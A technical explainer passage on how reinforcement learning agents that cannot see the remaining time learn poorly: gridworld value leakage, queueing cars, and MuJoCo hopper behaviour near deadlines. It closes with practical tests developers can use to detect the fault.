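Not every algorithm gives an agent even this benefit. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each situation and takes the one with the highest estimate. Singh and colleagues note that it is based on the assumption that the developer wants a deterministic policy. In the three-step drive, a deterministic driver without a clock can only queue every time or overtake every time. Overtaking is slightly better, so the best such driver collides in 11.1% of drives, more than four times the rate of a driver who sees the clock. Singh and colleagues also suspected that Q-learning would not generally find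 the best deterministic policy when the input hides part of the state.

A developer can also lose the benefit after training by running a randomised policy without the randomness. The best q in the three-step drive is about 0.506, so overtaking is slightly more likely than not. If the developer makes the agent always take its most likely action, it will overtake every time instead of about half the time, and its collision rate will rise from about 7% to 11.1%.

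### One estimate for several values

A missing clock also limits how accurate an agent's value estimates can be. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) proves that if the same input has different true values at two times, any single estimate must be wrong by at least half the difference at one of them.

Suppose a driver is one slot from the exit and always queues. Its chance of arriving is 0.875 with three steps left and 0.5 with one step left. An agent that cannot see the time left must use the same estimate in both cases, so it will be off by at least 0.1875 in one of them. If it averages the returns it has seen from that slot, its estimate will be about 0.79, because every drive includes the slot with three steps left but only a quarter include it with one step left. That estimate is about 0.09 too low at the start and 0.29 too high on the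 last step, when the driver most needs to know the risk of queueing.

An agent with wrong estimates can still choose the right action if it ranks its actions correctly. Pardo and colleagues give this as one reason why time-unaware agents often perform fairly well. They give several others. The time limit may be so long that the agent hardly ever reaches it. The input may reveal the time indirectly, for example through how far a robot has walked. The agent may rarely meet the same situation at different times, or the discount factor may be low enough to reduce the effect of the confusion.

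A longer limit can quickly shrink the disadvantage of having no clock, as it does for the driver one slot from the exit. When the limit is five steps or more, the best fixed policy is to queue every time, and the gap between this policy and a driver with a clock halves with each extra step. The gap is about two arrivals per hundred drives at five steps and less than one per million at twenty.

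## Why a gridworld agent sets off for goals it cannot reach

An agent that cannot see the time left can learn the wrong behaviour even when the right behaviour doesn't depend on it. In Queue of Cars and Last Moment, the agent falls short because no fixed policy can match one that takes the time left into account. Pardo and colleagues also built the Two-Goal Gridworld, where a fixed policy can be perfect. Their time-unaware agent still learned to accept penalties for journeys that could not succeed, entirely because of the way it learns.

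The agent moves around a grid with goals in two opposite corners. Reaching the top-right corner earns 50, reaching the bottom-left corner earns 20, and either one ends the episode. At each step, the agent can move to a neighbouring cell for a penalty of 1 or stay where it is without penalty. Moves always succeed. Each episode starts in a random non-goal cell and lasts at most three steps.

Pardo and colleagues used tabular Q-learning, which stores a value estimate for every action in every cell. The agents acted at random during training, which works because Q-learning estimates the value of the best actions whatever the agent does. The discount factor was 0.99, and training continued until the estimates settled.

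The time-aware agent had a separate table for each time step. It learned to go to the closest goal when there was enough time, and otherwise to stay put. The time-unaware agent had a single table, and learned to set off for a goal every time. If it started four or more moves from both goals, it made three moves, incurred three penalties and ran out of time, when it could have stayed still and incurred none.

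### How the value of a goal leaks outwards

An agent that moves into the large goal from the next cell loses 1 for the move, receives 50 and ends the episode. The estimate for that move therefore settles at 49, however much time is left. The estimate for moving into the small goal settles at 19.

Two moves from the large goal, the update depends on the hidden clock. If the episode continues after the move, Q-learning bootstraps from the next cell and the update is −1 + 0.99 · 49, or 47.5. If the move used up the last step, the update is just −1. Because starts and actions are random, the agent is about equally likely to be in a given cell with three, two or one steps left. One update in three therefore comes at a timeout, and the estimate settles at the average

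v = 2/3 · (−1 + 0.99 · v′) + 1/3 · (−1) = −1 + 0.66 · v′

where v′ is the highest estimate among the neighbouring cells. Starting from 49, this gives about 31.3 two moves from the large goal, 19.7 at three moves and 12.0 at four.

The table compares these estimates with the returns the agent could really get. The third column is the average return from heading straight for the large goal, if the agent is equally likely to have one, two or three steps left.

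| Moves to the large goal | Best return with three steps left | Average return from heading there | Learned estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 47.5 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| 3 | 46.0 | 14.3 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 0 | −2.0 | 12.0 |

Up to two moves from the goal, the learned estimate equals the true average. It is imprecise, but no single estimate would be more accurate for an agent that cannot see the time. At three or more moves, the estimate is higher than the true average. Pardo and colleagues call this a "leakage" of value to states that are out of reach.

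The error starts when the agent is three moves from the goal with two steps left. After one move, it is two moves away with one step left, so it cannot arrive. But Q-learning updates the estimate using 31.3, an average that includes visits with enough time to reach the goal. This makes the update 30.0, when the true return from heading for the goal is −2.0. With three steps left, using the same average makes the update too low, but only by half as much, so the errors do not cancel out.

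Episodes last only three steps, so from a cell four moves away the agent cannot reach the large goal within an episode. The estimate of 12.0 for that cell comes from bootstrapping, which joins the first move of one episode to what the agent learned in others. This is normally a strength, because it lets an agent learn a long route from short fragments, but here the resulting route is longer than an episode allows.

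Q-learning misjudges staying put too, so it does not look better than moving. Four moves from the large goal, the estimate for staying is 0.66 · 12.0, or 7.9, as if the agent could wait a step and then make the journey. Moving looks about 4 points better, although it actually loses 3 points over the episode and staying loses none.

In a large enough grid, the formula would make the agent set off for the large goal from up to seven moves away and for the small one from up to five. Beyond those distances, the penalties outweigh the leaked value.

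The one-third share of timeouts is a slight simplification. Episodes end when the agent reaches a goal, so it visits cells near a goal a little less often on the last step. If bumping into a wall leaves the agent where it is, the estimate two moves from the large goal is about 32 instead of 31.3, but the policy stays the same.

### A fixed deadline treated as a random ending

The agent's estimates would be correct in a different game, where each episode had a one-in-three chance of ending after every step. Episodes in that game would also last three steps on average if the agent never reached a goal, but some would last much longer. About 30% would continue long enough for a fourth move, so setting off for a goal four moves away would be a reasonable gamble. In the actual game, every episode ends by the third step, so the agent has no chance of reaching that goal.

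*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) shows that a constant chance of ending at each step has the same effect as a discount factor. In the gridworld, the agent appears to have a two-thirds chance of continuing at each step, and the developer has set γ to 0.99. Multiplied together, these act as a discount factor of 0.66.

The extra discounting greatly reduces how much further the agent will travel for a larger reward. With no time limit and a discount factor of 0.99, the goal worth 50 would be the better choice even if it were 22 moves further away than the goal worth 20. At 0.66, it is better only if it is at most two moves further away.

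Pardo and colleagues say the time-unaware agent always tries to reach the closest goal, but their formula implies a few narrow exceptions. In a five-by-five grid, some cells are three moves from the small goal and five from the large one. The formula gives the small goal a value of 6.6 and the large one 6.9, so an agent starting there would head for the large goal even though it could reach only the small one before the deadline.

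The resulting policy suits neither a task with a real three-step limit nor one where the limit is only a convenience for training. With a real limit, the agent should stay put when both goals are out of reach. Without one, it should head for the large goal from everywhere in a small grid, as it learns to do if it also bootstraps at timeouts. The time-unaware agent bootstraps often enough to set off for goals it cannot reach, but too rarely to learn the best policy for an unlimited task.

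Reinforcement learning software has often made it hard to tell timeouts from other endings. According to the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, older versions of OpenAI Gym, the library that preceded Gymnasium, used a single "done" signal for both. In July 2022, the foundation checked the top four Google results for tutorials on DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, and found that only one handled the difference correctly (*Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*).

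Separating the two signals would not fix the gridworld agent, however. Its time limit is part of the task, so Q-learning correctly counts no future reward at a timeout. The mistakes come from the other updates, which bootstrap from a cell without accounting for how little time is left.

### The best policy needs no clock

The best policy in the gridworld is to head for a goal from any cell within three moves of one, and to stay put everywhere else. Every episode starts with three steps left and every move succeeds, so an agent that follows this rule always has time to reach the goal it heads for. It does as well as the time-aware agent without observing the time.

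An agent could learn this policy from complete returns. If it is at least four moves from both goals, it cannot earn a goal reward in any episode, so every return from setting off is negative. For either goal, the average return from heading there is positive up to three moves away and negative beyond that. Pardo and colleagues note that Monte Carlo methods avoid the leakage because they do not bootstrap. Those methods would not help in longer versions of Last Moment, though, where even the best fixed policy earns nothing.

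The two methods can also give different values when the hidden information is something other than a deadline. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) explain in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* that one-step bootstrapping assumes the visible state contains everything relevant, while Monte Carlo estimates do not. They prove that both methods give the same values when this assumption holds. In a broad class of tasks with hidden information, the values almost always differ. In the gridworld, they differ by about 5 points three moves from the large goal and 14 points four moves away.

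*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) gives a similar example without a deadline. An agent stands at one of two labelled doors, and can enter or switch to the other door. One door leads to a treasure room that gives a reward of 1 on every step, and the other to a tiger's room that gives no reward. The agent can never leave a room, and both rooms are dark, so they look identical from inside. The agent can choose well from the labels alone.

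Suppose the agent always enters and is equally likely to start at either door or in either room. With a discount factor of 0.9, standing at the treasure door is worth 9 and standing at the tiger's door is worth 0. One-step bootstrapping values both at 4.5 because it uses the same average for the two dark rooms. At the tiger's door, it then estimates 4.5 for entering and 4.05 for switching doors. An agent that acted on these estimates would walk in to the tiger, even though the label in front of it gave it enough information to avoid doing so.

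*Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) separates the two sources of loss. The "policy-class gap" is the loss from having to act on incomplete information. The "learning gap" is the further loss from failing to find the best policy given that information. In the gridworld, the policy-class gap is zero, so the whole loss is a learning gap. In Last Moment with three or more steps, an agent that learns to stay put has no learning gap, but it still misses the reward that a time-aware agent would collect.

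Gözel calculated both gaps for a control problem in which an agent controls one quantity while a hidden one keeps disturbing it. The best policy that uses only the visible quantity performs 10.4% worse than an ideal controller. With one-step bootstrapping, the average update moves the agent away from that policy towards one that performs a further 35% worse, so the learning method does more harm than the missing information.

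Looking further ahead before bootstrapping almost removed the learning gap. Many algorithms control this with a parameter, λ, which runs from 0 for one-step bootstrapping to 1 for complete returns. In Gözel's calculations, the excess cost was still about a third at λ = 0.95, then fell to about 1% between 0.98 and 0.99. Trained PPO agents broadly followed this pattern. Showing them the last 32 observations made little difference, even though these contained enough information to estimate the hidden quantity.

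These figures come from a problem with no deadline, and Gözel found that a λ that works well in one environment can fail in another. In the gridworld, the required distance is easy to work out. Looking two steps ahead would reduce the estimate at four moves from the large goal from 12.0 to only about 8.6. Looking three steps ahead would remove the leak entirely, because no episode lasts longer than three steps.

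### Why the estimates shift during training

The apparent risk of a timeout in a gridworld cell depends on the agent's behaviour. It ranges from one in three if the agent never leaves the cell to zero if it always leaves in time. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) notes that a constant discount factor may misrepresent random endings if they depend on the agent's states or actions. The figure of 0.66 therefore applies only because the gridworld agent acted at random throughout training. If the agent had changed its behaviour as it learned, each cell would have had a different apparent discount factor, and these factors would have kept changing.

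*Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2025) studies a version of Q-learning that adds a term to the objective, for example to encourage exploration. It proves that this version converges even when the agent's input is incomplete, provided that the agent gathers its experience with a fixed policy and certain technical conditions hold. But the values it converges to depend on that policy, because the policy determines how often the agent meets each hidden situation. If the policy changes during training, the values the agent is moving towards change too.

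This can even drive an agent away from the best policy after the agent has found it. For example, an agent could be in a long corridor with the same rules as the gridworld and the 50-point goal at one end. It sets off only from cells within three moves of the goal and stays put everywhere else, apart from very rare experiments.

The agent now almost always leaves the third cell from the goal at the start of an episode, with enough time to reach the goal. The estimate for that cell therefore rises to 46.0. In the fourth cell, the agent waits for the whole episode, so a rare experimental move has a two-in-three chance of coming before the last step. The estimate for moving from there becomes −1 + 0.66 · 46.0, or 29.4, compared with 19.4 for staying. The agent therefore starts to leave the fourth cell too, although it cannot reach the goal from there.

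Once the agent sets off from the more distant cells too, it often passes through the third and second cells with too little time left. The estimates for those cells fall, and the estimate for moving from the fourth cell drops to 12.0, which is still high enough for the agent to keep setting off. Setting off looks more attractive the more reliably the agent waits, so one-step Q-learning cannot settle on the best policy here.

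Old experience also becomes misleading when an agent's behaviour changes. Many algorithms use experience replay, storing past steps in a buffer and learning from them repeatedly. Suppose an agent used to wait in a cell until the deadline but now leaves at once. A third of its stored steps from that cell may end in a timeout, while none of its new ones do. Replaying the old steps biases its estimate for that cell towards a timeout risk it no longer faces. Pardo and colleagues write that such past transitions "become obsolete", and a larger buffer can keep them in use for longer.

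## What simulated robots do with and without a clock

Queue of Cars and the gridworld are simple enough to solve on paper, but a walking robot is too complex for that, so Pardo and colleagues trained simulated robots with and without a clock and compared the results. A one-legged hopper trained with a clock threw itself forward just before the deadline, while in some of the experiments the hopper trained without one stood still for the whole episode.

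### One extra number in the input

Pardo and colleagues compared two versions of PPO, the algorithm that also trained the drivers in Queue of Cars, on a wide range of control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The standard version received the usual input, such as joint angles and speeds. The time-aware version also received the remaining time, as a number that fell from 1 at the start of the episode to −1 at the end. Both versions used the settings that PPO's designers had published and the same 10 random seeds.

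The benchmarks came with their own time limits, which were 1,000 steps for most of the robots but only 50 for Reacher, a two-jointed arm that has to bring its fingertip to a target. The team ran the comparison once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with a factor of 1, which gives later rewards their full weight.

They presented the scores as learning curves and gave no final figures in the text. Overall, they found that the extra number significantly improved performance and stability. The 2017 workshop version reached the same conclusion for the arm, the hopper and a balancing pendulum. It used 40 seeds, so a lucky choice of seeds is unlikely to explain the results on those three tasks.

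### Why the gap opens late in training

At a discount factor of 0.99, the two agents often learned equally well at first. The standard agent then levelled off while the time-aware agent kept improving, for example on the two-legged Walker2d and on Humanoid.

Pardo and colleagues attribute this to the agents' progress. Early in training, an agent falls long before the time limit in nearly every episode. It can learn to avoid falls without a clock, because its posture and speed show when it is about to fall. As it improves, more of its episodes last until the timeout, which can come in the middle of a good stride. The same stride then sometimes leads to hundreds of further rewards and sometimes to none, which produces the conflicting updates described for the gridworld.

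A missing clock can therefore do more harm as the agent gets better. A developer who compares the two versions only early in training could conclude that the clock makes no difference.

With a discount factor of 1, the standard agent often got drastically worse during training. The team attributes this to the returns, which count every later reward at full weight and so differ much more between the start and the end of an episode. The time-aware agent performed much better under the same conditions, so the high discount factor alone can't explain the failure.

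### One estimate for a thousand steps

The pendulum task shows the conflict most clearly. A cart has to keep a pole upright, and earns 1 point per step until the pole falls or 1,000 steps have passed. For an agent that never drops the pole, the true value with n steps left is

n, if γ = 1

100 · (1 − 0.99ⁿ), if γ = 0.99

Pardo and colleagues plotted the values the agents learned. The time-aware agent's estimates were accurate, falling in a straight line at γ = 1 and along a curve at γ = 0.99. The standard agent learned one constant value for the whole episode.

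The table shows how wrong a constant estimate must be if the agent balances perfectly and averages the complete returns from all 1,000 steps. The numbers are calculated from the reward rule, not read from the plots.

| Steps left | True value, γ = 1 | Constant estimate, γ = 1 | True value, γ = 0.99 | Constant estimate, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500.5 | 100.0 | 90.1 |
| 500 | 500 | 500.5 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
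| 100 | 100 | 500.5 | 63.4 | 90.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 500.5 | 9.6 | 90.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 500.5 | 1.0 | 90.1 |

At γ = 0.99, the constant estimate is within 10 points of the true value for 840 of the 1,000 steps and is far off only near the end. At γ = 1, it is within 100 points (the same share of the maximum) for only 200 steps.

Bootstrapping can make the estimate worse. To an agent without a clock, the timeout looks like a random event with a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step. If the ending were random, the agent could expect another 1,000 steps no matter how long it had been balancing. One-step bootstrapping at γ = 1 would therefore settle on an estimate of 1,000, which is right at the start of the episode and too high at every later step. PPO blends shorter and longer lookaheads, so its estimate would settle between 500.5 and 1,000.

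These errors matter because PPO judges each action against what the agent expected. On the last step, an agent that expects 500 points receives 1, so the actions just before the timeout look like bad mistakes, even if they kept the pole upright.

Keeping the pole upright is always the right thing to do, so an agent could play this task perfectly without a clock. In the workshop experiments, the standard agent still did worse than the agent with a clock. As in the gridworld, the hidden deadline interfered with learning a policy that doesn't depend on the time left.

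### The hopper's final leap

The hopper consists of a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, with three powered joints. The documentation page Farama Foundation's *Hopper* gives the reward for each step as

reward = 1 while upright + forward speed in metres per second − 0.001 × sum of the squared joint commands

Each joint command lies between −1 and 1, so the last term subtracts at most 0.003 points per step. The episode ends early if the torso drops below 0.7 metres or tilts by more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees.

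Pardo and colleagues shortened the time limit to 300 steps, or 2.4 seconds of simulated movement, and recorded the hopper's average pose at the end of the episode. The time-aware agent had reliably learned to jump forward just before the time limit, which they call a "photo finish". If the simulation had continued, the jump would generally have ended in a fall. The standard agent did not learn this jump.

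The reward makes the jump worthwhile. A step lasts 0.008 seconds, so the rewards for speed add up to 125 points per metre. To illustrate how much the timing matters, suppose the hopper normally moves at 2 metres per second and earns about 3 points per step. It can also dive for 40 steps at an average of 3 metres per second, but the dive ends in a fall.

If the dive ends exactly at the deadline, the hopper gains 40 points. If the dive starts with 200 steps left, the hopper still gains 40 points but loses the 160 steps after the fall, which would have earned about 480 points. The dive raises the total score only if the fall comes within about the last 13 steps. The agent therefore needs to know the time quite precisely, and without a clock it does better never to dive.

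Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, support one part of this reasoning. They trained the hopper with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. In their version of the task, the simulator stood the robot up after a fall and the agent could keep earning rewards. The agent learned to dive, fall and dive again, because diving moved it forward faster than hopping. In most runs, it earned more reward per step than an agent trained in ordinary episodes.

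Farrahi and Mahmood's experiment shows that the hopper will dive whenever falling loses it almost no reward. This is also true in the last moments before a deadline, though they did not test a clock. They stopped the diving by removing the constant reward for staying upright and subtracting 500 points for each fall. A developer who dislikes the final leap could also penalise falls, much as a collision penalty would stop the driver's last-second overtaking.

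Older versions of the benchmark, including the version 1 that Pardo and colleagues used, penalized a last-second fall slightly less than version 5 does. According to the Farama Foundation, a bug gave the hopper its 1 point for being upright on every step, even one on which it had fallen. Version 5 fixed this, so a hopper that falls on the final step now loses that point. This change is far too small to remove the incentive to leap.

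### Standing still for the bonus

Pardo and colleagues reliably found that, at a discount factor of 1, the standard hopper learned to actively stay in place. A one-legged robot has to keep correcting its balance to remain upright, so the agent had learned a skill, though not the one its developers wanted. The researchers' explanation is that it collected at least the reward for staying upright.

Standing still earns about 1 point per step, or 300 points over a 300-step episode. Farrahi and Mahmood put its return at around 1,000 over the usual 1,000 steps. Hopping steadily at 2 metres per second would earn about three times as much in the same time, and an agent doesn't need a clock to do it.

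The hopper's idleness was therefore a failure to learn, since a better fixed policy existed. In Last Moment with three or more steps, by contrast, staying put was the best that any agent without a clock could do.

The reward may explain this behaviour, although the experiments did not test the explanation. Hopping earns more reward per step, but a clumsy hopper may fall and lose the rest of the episode. Suppose it moves at 1 metre per second and so earns 2 points per step, compared with 1 for standing still. With γ = 1 and 300 steps, hopping is better than standing only if the chance of a fall is below about one in 190 per step. A half-trained agent could easily fall more often than that, in which case standing still is the better choice.

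To get past this stage, the agent has to detect that slightly better hopping brings slightly higher returns. Without a clock, the return from the same pose also varies by hundreds of points depending on the hidden time, which could hide these small gains. A time-aware agent can account for the time left when it evaluates a hop.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the agent should also be less cautious, because it gives less weight to the later rewards it would lose by falling. Hopping at 1 metre per second is then better than standing once the chance of a fall is below about one in 90 per step. This makes it easier for the agent to go from standing still to moving, with or without a clock.

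An agent can also stand still for reasons unrelated to deadlines, so idleness alone doesn't show that a missing clock is the cause. When Farrahi and Mahmood stopped returning the Reacher arm to its starting position every 50 steps, it often stayed motionless for long periods. In most runs, it failed to learn or learned much more slowly. They traced the problem to poor exploration. The arm visited too few positions to find its targets.

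### When a missing clock costs little

Some tasks suit an agent without a clock much better than others, such as those in which it hardly ever reaches the time limit. Pardo and colleagues give the example of Atari games, which have a five-minute limit. A robot that still falls over early in every episode doesn't reach the limit either, but that changes as it improves.

Discounting protects an agent from an unseen timeout much more in a long episode than in a short one. For an agent that earns a steady reward, a timeout n steps away lowers the value of its current state by a fraction γⁿ. At γ = 0.99, the reduction is more than a tenth only during the last 229 steps. Those steps make up less than a quarter of a 1,000-step episode, about three quarters of the 300-step episodes in the hopper experiment, and all of a 50-step episode. At γ = 1 there is no discounting, so the agent has no such protection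 in an episode of any length.

The distance a robot has travelled can stand in for a clock only if the robot moves at a steady speed. The hopper doesn't have this clue by default, because the Farama Foundation leaves the robot's forward position out of its input to encourage it to move the same way wherever it is. A developer can include the position with a single setting, which could unintentionally give the agent a rough clock.

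The hopper also repeats nearly the same movements throughout the episode, so it is often in the same situation at different times. A robot that assembles a device in a fixed order would need a clock less, since each stage shows roughly how much time has passed.

Developers often give an agent memory, either by supplying its last few observations or by using a recurrent neural network, which carries information from step to step. Pardo and colleagues accept that memory may partly make up for a missing clock, but consider it simpler to supply the time directly. A few recent observations are unlikely to help the hopper, because its hops look much the same near the start of an episode as near the end.

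### Later tests of the same idea

The main experiments used one algorithm and early versions of the benchmarks. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a paper mainly about how robots should vary their movements while learning, later compared agents that could and could not see the remaining time in PyBullet, a different physics simulator. It reports "a great impact on performance" for both PPO and SAC, which suggests that the benefit is not limited to PPO or to MuJoCo.

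Pardo (2020), in *Tonic*, a software library for this kind of research, helps to explain where the benefit comes from. The test compared three versions of PPO:

- The first had no clock and treated timeouts as real endings.
- The second also treated timeouts as real endings, but could see the remaining time.
- The third had no clock, and used partial-episode bootstrapping to carry on estimating future rewards at a timeout.

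The agent needed the clock to cope when timeouts counted as real endings. The third version still did best, although it could not time a final leap because it could not tell when the episode would end. On these benchmarks, then, most of the harm from a hidden deadline seems to come from the conflicting updates rather than from missed last-moment gains. The hopper's reward fits this, since a well-timed dive in the example above adds only 40 points to a return of about 900. Pardo led both this test and the original experiments, so the two are not independent.

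A clock can also raise an agent's score for reasons that have little to do with the deadline. Pardo and colleagues point out that if a task always starts the same way and involves no chance, the agent can learn which action to take at each time step without looking at anything else. The hopper task comes close to meeting these conditions because the hopper's starting position varies only slightly. Part of the improvement on the control tasks could therefore come from memorised sequences of movements.

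SB3-Contrib's *Gym Wrappers*, part of a widely used set of training tools, includes code that adds the remaining time to an agent's input. The code also has a test mode that holds the clock at zero, so that a developer can check whether the agent has merely learned a fixed sequence of actions.

The most recent comparison, in *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), covers 50 Atari games. The paper introduces an agent that sees the current time step and uses a new form of discounting designed to keep its plans consistent as time passes. This agent beat a standard agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and no time input in 40 of the games, with a median improvement of 51.3%.

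The two agents also differed in how they discounted rewards, so this result does not show how much the time input would achieve alone. Compared with an agent that saw the time but used an older form of discounting, the new agent did better in 33 of the 50 games, with an average improvement of 15.73%. The discounting therefore accounts for some of its success. Each result also rests on only three seeds per game.

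In the GitHub discussion *PPO Implementation Ignores Time Limits*, one developer wrote that handling time limits properly does not usually make a significant difference to performance. The developer gave no measurements and was discussing how the algorithm treats timeouts, not whether the agent sees a clock. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a large study of PPO and similar algorithms, notes that hiding the number of remaining steps from the agent may make learning harder.

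Each view can be right, depending on the task. With a limit of 1,000 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a timeout has little effect on the agent's estimates for most of the episode, so a developer may see no difference. The same developer could see a large difference after shortening the episodes to 300 steps or raising the discount factor to 1.

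## Test a trained agent for the fault

An agent that takes risks or stands still near the time limit may be behaving optimally for its reward function. A developer should therefore work out the optimal behaviour, at least roughly, before looking for a fault.

Idleness can have causes other than a hidden deadline, as it did for the Reacher arm. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes agents that learn to do nothing in Pitfall and Tennis, for example by never serving in Tennis, because random exploration brings far more penalties than rewards.

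The five tests below start with what the agent can see and end with what it does once the old deadline has passed.

### Look for anything that tracks the time

The first step is to check whether the agent's inputs include a clock. In Gymnasium, the code that enforces a time limit counts steps internally but does not add the count to the agent's input. An agent trained with it therefore has no clock unless the developer adds one or the task already includes one.

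An agent can sometimes tell the time from clues that are easy to miss, such as the distance a robot has travelled or a camera image. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied agents that play Sonic the Hedgehog, a game with a score and a timer in the corner of the screen. An agent that saw only this corner still reached the reward target set for training. When the team blacked out the corner during training, scores on new levels rose by about 10%. The agents had been relying too much on the display, which is the opposite of the fault a developer is looking for here.

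An agent can also learn to keep time without being given a clock. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained agents to observe an interval of up to 1.7 seconds and then wait equally long. An agent with a recurrent network did this almost perfectly, using network activity that rose and fell like a counter. An agent with no memory also learned the task, though less accurately. It moved its gaze along a fixed path, so where it was looking showed how much time had passed.

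To find such clues, a developer can record many episodes and fit a simple model that predicts the remaining time from the agent's inputs. For an agent with memory, the model should also receive the agent's internal state. If the model predicts well on new episodes, the agent has information about the remaining time, although it may not use it.

Success at a timed task does not prove that the agent uses the time either. In *Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to take soup out of an oven with a hidden timer, and it can succeed by trying the oven at every step. *Chronocooked* therefore records when the agent begins its final unbroken run of attempts. A run that begins as soon as the oven starts shows no timekeeping, while one that begins close to the right moment suggests the agent has learned the cooking time. Recurrent agents with enough memory could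 do the timing tasks, but agents without recurrence had only limited success.

### Change the time left and nothing else

The next test puts the agent in the same state with different amounts of time left. The developer plots the probability of each action and the agent's value estimate against the time left.

For a driver one slot from the exit in Queue of Cars, the probability of overtaking should be near zero with five to two steps left and near one on the last step. The value should fall from about 0.99 with five steps left to 0.80 with one. If the driver tosses a coin at every step instead, the probability stays at 0.5 and its value estimate stays constant too.

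Two flat lines mean that the clock is absent or that the agent ignores it. This is a fault only if at least one line should change as the deadline approaches. In the pendulum task with a real deadline, the value should fall, but the agent should keep balancing the pole in the same way throughout. In Queue of Cars, queueing is best in every slot when at least 13 steps remain, so the developer has to include the last few steps in the plot. If the time limit exists only to help training, both lines should be flat.

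Agents with memory need a different test, because moving the car to another slot or changing the counter does not change what the agent remembers. The developer should let such an agent play normally, then compare what it does in the same slot at different times.

If the task is too complex to solve, the developer can still specify how the output should change when the input changes. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and *Gimitest* (2026) applies it to trained policies. In Queue of Cars, having less time left in the same slot should never make overtaking less likely while the exit is within reach, and should never raise the value. An agent that breaks either rule has learned something wrong.

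*Gimitest* points out that such rules are necessary but not sufficient for a correct policy. An agent that ignores the clock passes both of these rules, because its behavior doesn't change with the time left and so never changes in the wrong direction. The developer therefore needs to add a rule that requires a change, such as a clear rise in overtaking on the last step.

### Show the agent a false clock

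If the input includes the remaining time, the developer can give the agent a false value and see whether its behaviour changes. Suppose a driver starts one slot from the exit with three steps left and always takes the best action for the time it sees.

| Clock reading | Arrives | Collides | Runs out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Always three steps left | 87.5% | 0% | 12.5% |
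| Always one step left | 88.8% | 11.1% | 0.1% |

A driver that ignores the clock gets the same results with all three readings, apart from chance.

According to its documentation, the SB3-Contrib test mode freezes the clock at zero, which would mean no time is left. But the code, in SB3-Contrib's *Source code for sb3_contrib.common.wrappers.time_feature*, sets it to 1, which means all the time is left. A developer who trusted the documentation would expect the agent to gamble throughout the episode and, if it didn't, could wrongly conclude that it ignores the clock.

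False readings should also be plausible. In the 20-step version of Queue of Cars, a driver needs at least eight steps to reach the last slot, so it never has more than 12 steps left there. If the developer shows the agent a reading of 20 in that slot, it may behave oddly only because it has never met that combination of slot and reading.

Changing the input is a more reliable test than a saliency map, an image that highlights the parts of the input with the most influence on the agent. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested an agent on the maze game Amidar, where the maps often highlighted the displayed score. They froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's rewards changed by different amounts, but the maps stayed almost the same. A map that highlights a clock therefore doesn't show what the agent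 does with the clock.

Atrey and colleagues also warn that repeated changes work poorly on agents with memory. The developer should start a new episode, with the memory cleared, for each false reading.

If freezing the clock ruins the agent's performance instead of shifting when it takes risks, the agent may have memorised a sequence of actions and be using the clock to keep its place. To check, the developer can make the simulator randomly repeat the agent's previous action, as Toromanoff and colleagues do with a probability of 25%. This disrupts a memorised sequence much more than a policy that responds to the current state.

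### Solve a small version and count each kind of ending

Exact answers are available for small tasks. AgileRL's *Probe Environments* are tiny tasks that come with the correct values and policies, so developers can compare them with what an agent has learned. The drive from the last slot can serve the same purpose for deadlines.

As calculated earlier for a three-step limit, letting the agent see the clock raises the best arrival rate from about 90.4% to 95%. Collisions fall from 7.0% to 2.5% of drives, while timeouts barely change, from 2.7% to 2.5%.

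The average score in this task is the arrival rate, which can hide opposite faults. A driver that always queues and one that always overtakes arrive almost equally often. Telling them apart reliably by score would take nearly 10,000 drives with each, but a few dozen are usually enough to show that only one of them crashes.

A drive should count as a timeout only if it is truncated and not terminated, because Gymnasium sets its "truncated" signal on the last allowed step even if the car arrives or collides on that step. The driver with a clock reaches the last allowed step in 25% of drives, and the driver without one does so in 9%. Counting every truncated drive as a timeout would therefore make the driver with a clock, which is the better driver, seem to run out of time far more often.

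How many drives does the comparison need? Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, give a standard formula for comparing two proportions:

n = [z₁ · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of drives for each agent, p₁ and p₂ are the two collision rates, and p̄ is their average. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

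For collision rates of 2.5% and 6.95%, the formula gives about 356 drives per agent for an 80% chance of detection and about 476 for a 90% chance. The other outcomes are less useful because they require more drives. For an 80% chance, arrivals require about 492 drives per agent, and timeouts require about 100,000 because their rates are so similar.

A developer with only one agent to test can compare it with the exact optimum of 2.5%, which needs no simulation. By a similar approximation, this test takes about 140 drives. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples that number.

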